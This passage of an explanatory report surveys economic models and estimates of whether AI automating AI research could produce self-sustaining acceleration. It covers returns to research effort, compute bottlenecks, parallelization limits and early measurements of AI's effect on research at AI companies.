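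For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single measurement of progress, the average time efficiency took to double. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. The figure for logic solvers, the highest in the table, is especially uncertain because it relies on another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues inferred from this remark that the algorithms, like the hardware, had doubled in efficiency every two years.

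With so little data, they had to start from a prior, a range of values they considered possible in advance. The prior was wide, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and a single measurement narrowed it a great deal. But the result depends on Jones's equation being right, and one measurement is not enough to test whether the equation fits.

Erdil and colleagues' work also weakens the critics' evidence. When they re-analysed the data on US productivity, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on it. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating the effect of extra researchers from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The low *r* for the economy holds up if one assumes that researchers matter, but the data give little reason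 to assume it. Erdil and colleagues think similar doubts apply to the other fields Bloom and his co-authors studied, including Moore's law.

### Estimates for language models

The 2024 study did not cover language models, the systems that might automate AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added them. Its central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only language models have a 90 per cent range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The range is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

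They also tried measuring research effort from OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, about its share of research costs, which meant total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that the efficiency of training language models tripled each year. These inputs give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

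Small changes in these inputs would change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues recommend the same general method and list the available data, including a 2026 estimate, covering every part of AI software, that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that would put *r* at about 2. They warn that estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, so nobody can be very confident about how fast efficiency has grown recently.

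Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought relied more on judgement. They began with the estimates for chess, computer vision and the other fields, and added a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. They got that figure by dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by 7 per cent growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They then argued that *r* might be up to twice as high because the data omit improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompts and tools, and might double again because new abilities matter as well as efficiency. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this correction could push all of their own estimates below 1.

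The difference greatly affects the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. They assumed that AI does all the research and that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, its recent doubling time. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

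If *r* is 0.8 instead, with the same λ, each doubling takes 27 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take almost 11 years, compared with a little over three at a constant pace. An *r* of 0.8 lies inside two of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges, so their data are consistent with both outcomes. The calculation starts from today's pace, so all of these times would be shorter if the pace jumped when AI took over the research.

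### Naam's weak loop

Naam was much more sceptical in September 2026. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, and that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. He also thinks OpenAI's data point to a weak loop.

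This may not contradict the estimates of *r*, which give the loop's strength when research is fully automated. Suppose that *r* is 1.4 but people still do most of the research, so that a 1 per cent improvement in software adds only 0.1 per cent to total research effort. The loop's strength is then 0.14, within Naam's range. Full automation would raise it to 1.4, even if ideas became no easier to find. A weak loop in 2026 is therefore no evidence that returns to research are low.

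But Naam says he is asking whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. If his figure applies to that case, it implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2. That is below all the estimates for software, and even below the estimate for the US economy.

The argument about exponentially growing resources also depends on how capability is measured. Naam uses two measures, and the same spending has bought linear progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index and exponential progress on METR's time horizon. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually brings exponentially growing results, since Jones's equation describes that pattern. On such a scale, needing exponentially more resources is normal whether *r* is above or below 1, and what matters is whether results or effort grow faster.

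Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, writes that he "could well be next", and calls for better data. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, says he is agnostic because the case has to rely on many assumptions.

### Why human research may be a poor guide

All the estimates of *r* come from a period when people did the research, and even for human research they have errors in both directions. Counting authors who write about language misses ideas from other areas of AI. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which came to language models largely from computer vision. If the wider field grew more slowly than language research, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

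But computing power was also growing quickly during the same years. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Researchers may get credit for gains that depended on having more chips, in which case the estimates are too high. The estimates also measure the computing power required to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power required to use the trained model. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for training and use.

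Jones's equation may fail when research is automated. He wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply the research workforce many times over in a few years. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can add. This is more realistic but harder to estimate.

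They don't think further statistical work on the existing data will help much. They would prefer experiments, for example to find out how much software progress comes from better training data, which might be harder for AI to keep improving than algorithms.

### The apple-picking model

AI researchers may also differ from human ones in the kinds of ideas they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. It picks faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the upper branches. If *h* is the share of the apples within its reach, then

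share of apples left = h × e^−(H + G) + (1 − h) × e^−H

Here *H* is human effort and *G* is the agent's effort, each multiplied by that kind of picker's speed. People find apples everywhere on the tree, but *G* appears only in the term for the lower branches.

Suppose the agent can reach only the lower branches, which held 60 per cent of the apples, and people have already picked half the apples on every branch. That leaves 30 per cent of the original crop on the lower branches and 20 per cent on the higher ones. Once the agent has picked all the apples on the lower branches, running it for longer or running more copies achieves nothing. If people then put in as much effort as before, they halve the remaining 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Without the agent, the same effort would have left 25 per cent. The agent provides a one-time gain, but each further halving still takes people as much effort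 as before.

Cunningham and Shetty find this pattern in the evidence up to March 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, participants had set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two contributions made with AI replaced slow code with faster library calls and combined two operations on the chip, which sped up training by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Muon, a training method invented by people, had cut the training time by 21 per cent, and companies have since used it to train much larger models.

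From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent could do about a week's worth of professional work on an already well-optimised program, though elsewhere in the note they say about a month. Running the agent twice does not achieve twice as much. They write that two agents are not as good as two people, even if one agent may be as good as one person.

This matters for *r* because Jones's equation represents the state of knowledge as a single number, so shallow and deep discoveries count equally if they bring the same gain in efficiency. In the apple-picking model, returns to human effort can stay constant while returns to the agent's effort fall, so an *r* measured from human research would overstate what additional copies of the same agent could do.

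Self-improvement is still possible, because the discoveries an AI system makes can help build a more capable successor. In terms of METR's measure, progress accelerates if each doubling of the time horizon lets AI systems improve their successors enough to more than double the horizon again. That depends on how many discoveries are only slightly harder than the ones AI can already make. If there are plenty, each generation can make the next ones without human help, but if there are none, progress has to wait for people. Once AI can make every discovery that people can, the difference between AI and human effort disappears.

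Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept and do not estimate how the discoveries are spread. They also leave out how AI helps human researchers. Their examples are from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and companies have released stronger models since, so their picture of AI's abilities is out of date even if their picture of how discoveries are spread is right.

### A thousand copies of one researcher

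A related dispute is whether copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as the same number of different people. It arose in an online discussion of a draft of *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. *Rebooting the Singularity* assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the software.

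A critic objected that two new hires bring different ideas, training and experience, while two copies of an AI system are identical. The critic also cited OpenAI's finding that accuracy rises by equal steps only when computing power rises exponentially. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of trying to do better on one. He gave the example of duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. Her copies would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. A company that hires more people, by contrast, draws on a limited pool of talent, so the average new recruit gets worse.

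The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory" in which nobody noticed her blind spots. The critic thought science depends on disagreement between different people, and doubted that five instances of a chatbot would come up with ideas five times as good for a research project.

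The disagreement is partly about how easily research can be divided among copies. Testing 700 small changes is easy to divide, but finding one deep idea may not be. The models show how large the loss from copying would have to be to prevent acceleration. If doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research effort by 2^γ, self-improvement accelerates when γ × *r* is greater than 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson set γ to 1, so doubling the copies doubles the effort. If doubling the copies multiplied useful effort by only 1.6, γ would be about 0.68 and *r* would have to exceed about 1.5. That is slightly above the central estimate for computer vision but below the one for language models. If it multiplied effort by 1.4, *r* would have to exceed about 2.

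Estimates from human research already account for duplicated work, so γ needs to cover only the additional loss from the copies being alike. γ could also be greater than 1, because a company could use the efficiency that lets it run more copies to train a better model instead. As Chan and colleagues note, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. The critic's point about identical copies is weaker if successive models think differently, or if a company runs several models side by side.

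The same critic found mistakes in the draft's figures for *r*. The range for computer vision started at 0.082 instead of 0.82, and the figure for linear programming was 1.51, although the central estimate of Erdil and colleagues was 1.08. Kirk-Giannini corrected the first. He explained that 1.51 was the simple ratio of growth rates, which he had meant to use throughout because he thought it depended less on the choice of model. The draft's figure for reinforcement learning should therefore have been 1.66, not 1.58. None of these corrections moves an estimate across 1. But relying on the simple ratio is risky, because the two methods disagree most in chess, where the data are best, and there the simple ratio is on the wrong side of 1.

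### How far away the limits are

Even if *r* is well above 1 today, it can't stay there. Forethought accepts that a fixed stock of chips can support only so much intelligence, and that *r* falls to zero at that limit, where more research brings no further gain. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will be close to the limit. They expect companies to train those systems with far more computing power than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

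Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 study by Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching effective limits. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at 60 per cent, and ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In about 60 per cent of these, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten years did. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose, which are largely guesses, especially for the distance to the limits.

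That distance affects how far an explosion goes much more than how long it lasts. With Chan and colleagues' figures, software becomes a hundred times more efficient in about 16 months. If *r* then stayed the same, a further ten-thousandfold gain would take only about three more months. If the limit were close to the hundredfold mark, that further gain would be impossible, and researchers measuring *r* beforehand might see little sign that it was about to fall.

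## Can a bottleneck stop self-improvement?

Self-improvement could also stall while good ideas were still plentiful, if AI sped up most of the research but one necessary step stayed slow. Such bottlenecks are among Thorstad's reasons for doubt. In an example he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, so the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

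Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can speed up the 90 days of coding and analysis, but the other 10 days are a training run of fixed length.

| Speed of coding and analysis | Length of the project | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 55 days | 1.8 times as fast |
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| instantaneous | 10 days | 10 times |

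Once coding and analysis are 100 times as fast, any further speedup saves less than a day. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. That follows if an explosion means growth that keeps speeding up, but under Chan and colleagues' definition, a tenfold speed-up would be enough. The fixed training run also limits how quickly capability rises but not how high it can go.

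### How easily one input replaces another

The example assumes that nothing can make up for the slow step. In practice, researchers with little computing power can think harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

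A standard formula for research effort, with equal weight on computing power *K* and labour *L*, is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *KL*. The table shows how much research effort increases when AI multiplies the supply of labour but computing power stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
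|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. If σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is so high that it would make little difference for a long time. Showing that labour and computing power are complements therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not a large speed-up.

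The row for 0.5 also describes a program whose two parts each account for half of its computing cost. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI can improve only one of the parts. Because the costs add, the program's overall efficiency *A* follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the second part makes the program 0.5 per cent more efficient. After the second part has become ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent, and after a thousandfold gain it adds 0.001 per cent. The feedback fades even if AI keeps improving that part as fast as ever. It recovers only if AI starts to improve the other part too.

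### Automating more of the work

The nine-tenths example holds the automated share fixed. If AI could speed up 99 per cent of the process, the maximum speed-up would be 100 times instead of ten, and at 99.9 per cent it would be 1,000 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether automation could spread fast enough to keep the remaining tasks from becoming a bottleneck.

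In this model, AI never takes over all the research. People always have some tasks left, but their share keeps shrinking. If AI labour on the other tasks were unlimited, research capacity would be

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. If α is 0.9 and σ is 0, capacity is ten times *L*, as in the nine-tenths example. If σ is instead 0.61, Tadepalli's central estimate, capacity is about 370 times *L*.

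The limit therefore rises as AI learns more tasks, and progress can keep accelerating without full automation. But AI also has to produce more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Otherwise, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks while new ideas get harder to find. In the model, each requirement has its own measure of the returns to research effort, and acceleration can sustain itself only if both measures are above 1.

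Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability from METR's time horizon. In METR's set of tasks, long tasks are rare enough that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. About 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon comes from better software and the rest from more computing power. From these figures, Tadepalli calculates returns of 3.45 for capability. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, which is the ratio of the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold) to the yearly growth in research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold).

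The estimated returns range widely, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 per cent, only the return for capability was. The 49 per cent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a probability. The return for efficiency also depends on what counts as research effort. If effort includes computing power and grew 3.2-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, the return falls to about 0.8.

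The model is a good reply to the claim that any remaining human task must stop an explosion. But it assumes that AI can't do the remaining tasks only because they are too long, and that the horizon will eventually reach all of them. If AI could never learn 5 per cent of the tasks, the limit would stop rising. Chan and colleagues report a similar finding by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for software and hardware research together, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

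### Scarce computing power

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace it. They added both inputs to an equation like Jones's and worked out when progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the labour and the stock of chips stayed fixed:

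- If σ is above 1, acceleration requires returns to research effort, *r*, above 1, just as in the models without a computing bottleneck.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With equal weights, *r* must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

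A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible uses more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ is the size of this response. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for each company's models. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

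When they measured computing power in ordinary units, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing power were strong substitutes. They then measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

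Both answers come from the same change in spending. Over these years, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a shrinking share on wages. The price of a unit of computing power fell steeply. Since computing took a larger share of the budget even as it got cheaper, the companies must have been using a lot more of it in place of researchers' work. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If that is the price that matters, the companies spent a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive, so they must have found it hard to replace them with researchers' work.

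So the disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and these data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs in the second estimate. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

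The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar to their main ones, but 0.89 is below the threshold in their own model. In the table above, a σ of about 0.9 would still allow a very large speed-up before limited computing power ended it.

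AI companies could also get more out of their existing chips by choosing experiments more carefully, or by running small ones and extrapolating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate makes no difference because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, that number would keep rising on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

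### Improvements that need scale

The history of language models gives some reason to worry about small experiments. By one estimate, better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible by replacing the modern features of a small transformer with older ones. Most of the features had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch from an earlier design called the LSTM to the transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for changes that were not tested brought the total to about 76.

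They attribute most of the gap to the size of the training run. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, but only a 29th as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolate to the training runs of 2023, the changes they considered give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data, and the benefits of both depend on scale.

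Much of what looks like steady progress in methods may therefore have come from companies using the same methods on ever more chips. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this can distort the measurements. As training runs grow, a modern type of transformer appears to get 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it stays exactly twice as efficient.

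The difference matters for estimates of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the results as progress of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI uses threefold progress and gives an *r* of about 0.96. Using 1.5-fold progress instead would lower *r* to about 0.35.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

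C = min(A, T) × T

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the computing power used for training. The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, so better methods help only while *A* is less than *T*.

| Methods (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first tenfold improvement in methods raises capability tenfold, but the next has no effect until the company gets more chips. An AI that automated all research in this scenario would soon accumulate good methods that it couldn't use.

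But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because those were the methods their employers wanted. Companies expected more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that would help if the number stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would search for different methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Participants in the public contest that Cunningham and Shetty describe achieved a 32-fold gain without increasing scale, which offers some support for this, though part of the gain came from faster code.

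Gundlach and colleagues' figures are also uncertain. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the results for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The study covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

### Data, judgement and slow tests

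The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader case for bottlenecks in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay for the newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but thinks the process loses efficiency as companies add more agents and computing power. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert first objects that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can reduce a model's error on a single test by trying many changes, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, he says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other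 things. He recalls that "AutoML", an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, was very popular during his doctorate but never changed his work.

He also doubts that anyone can direct huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI models to have the same problem when they manage other agents. People will also still decide who gets the computing power, and he finds it unlikely that a company would give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone.

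These are a practitioner's observations, and Lambert doesn't measure how much efficiency the process loses. His point about human managers would apply less if AI could choose its own research directions, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Lambert also believes AI could still become able to replace most remote workers despite these limits.

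Phil Trammell, whose alternative to Jones's equation Ho and Whitfill mention, has put the problem of many agents into a model. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and try again. He adds a limit on how much research a field can usefully do at once, which rises as tools for dividing and combining the work improve. What happens next depends on how fast it rises:

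- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it makes no difference.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

AI agents might be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, results and everything they have learned. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain and still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Historical data can't show how far the limit would rise, because the supply of researchers has never grown fast enough to test it.

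Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having a model generate its own attempts, checking them by computer and training the model on the successes. Much of AI research also allows quick checks, because an agent can make a change and see whether training improves. Biology, by contrast, often requires slow and expensive real-world experiments.

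This difference could make progress very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI software, mathematics and code, while abilities that are harder to test lag behind. Software efficiency might then rise explosively without a similar rise in what AI can do for the rest of the economy. But a narrow system might also discover a better way to learn, which would help with everything else.

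Even in AI research, some tests are slow. A large training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between model generations unless companies find another way to improve their models. They can improve an existing model with more post-training, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

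### More chips and more money

Most of these arguments assume a fixed stock of chips, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI could help it grow faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three kinds of feedback, through software, through better chip designs, and through robots that build more chip factories.

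| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this feedback alone accelerates progress | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 per cent when chip production is included. These rough judgements assume that AI can do all the work involved and that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. The figure is higher with chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes the growth accelerate. If software feedback alone were too weak to accelerate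 progress, Forethought thinks progress might start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up only later.

Revenue from AI can also pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this economic feedback to that of the feedback through software. If software contributed 0.6, computing power and data for training 0.2, and computing power for research 0.3, the total would be 1.1, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This calculation assumes that investment rises in step with revenue.

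Cunningham and colleagues say this feedback clearly already operates inside AI companies, although the companies' spending depends much more on investors' expectations than on revenue. The feedback could weaken if the economy grew too slowly to support ever larger investments. Politics could also weaken it. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

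Even with more chips and money, the laws of physics would still limit AI progress. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser chips are harder to keep from overheating, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles. Forethought estimates that chips could improve a millionfold within physical limits, but only about a hundredfold with the current kind of technology. Some limits that Ord lists, such as those of neural networks, could stop progress much sooner, but AI might get past them by finding a different approach.

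### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test of the computing bottleneck would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan to run such trials. Cunningham and colleagues note that these trials are expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper method would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

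The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. Under the formula used earlier, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, and few managers could tell these increases apart. The gap widens as labour grows. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if it is 2, while 1,000 times the labour would multiply it by 2 and 266 respectively. Nobody could hire enough people to test increases that large, but a company could run enough AI agents, if the agents were good enough to stand in for researchers.

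Researchers could find out whether better methods depend on more chips by testing each new method at several scales. They could also ask a team to make as much progress as possible with a small, fixed amount of computing power. If the team kept finding large improvements, the history that Gundlach and colleagues describe would be a poor guide to what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips.

To test the limit on parallel work, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. The fixed period matters because progress can slow either when agents duplicate one another's work or when the easy ideas run out. METR found that agents working on the small training contest make little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, but that result doesn't show which cause is responsible. Repeating the test with better coordination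 tools would show whether the limit changes.

Tadepalli would start by measuring how quickly the computing power needed to run the leading models is falling for a fixed level of performance. In the simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure it without running a new experiment on their researchers, because they know how much computing power their own models use.

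## What do measurements of AI companies show so far?

AI companies publish few of the figures needed to measure how strongly AI feeds back into AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the available figures and concluded that the feedback was getting stronger but could not yet sustain an acceleration. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be true, because AI can speed research up a great deal while the feedback is still too weak to keep research accelerating.

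### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback as

strength = r × 6.5 × u

They set *r*, the returns to research effort, to 1 because efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with the computing power used to train them. At that value, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point, *u*, is unknown. Acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1, so *u* has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

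If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. The next doubling will therefore take longer unless the 4.5 points gained from the last one double research effort, which they do if each point adds about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

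To estimate the actual strength, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives a strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

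The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Assumption | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year | 0.2 |
| Doubling efficiency adds 3.7 points | 0.47 |
| Research effort rose twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| Effort rose 1.5-fold over the first 10 points, then to fourfold over the last 6 | 1.06 over the last 6 |

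The estimates of yearly progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Growth in research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the strength falls to 0.38.

The figure of 6.5 assumes that better methods raise a model's score as much as an equal increase in training compute would. That assumption may be wrong if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, many improvements work well only at large scale. The figure may also be slightly too high. With efficiency tripling and training compute growing four- to fivefold each year, it implies that scores should rise by about 17 points a year, but the top score has risen by about 14. Matching the actual rise would take 3.7 points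 per doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs computing power, so even if staff did four times as much work, research effort would grow by less than that. If labour and computing power matter equally, it would only double. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not the Opus 4.8 model used to count the 16 points.

As the bottom row shows, if AI helped little at first and much more later, the feedback could have passed the threshold recently while the average stayed well below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to rise, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

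### How much AI helps researchers

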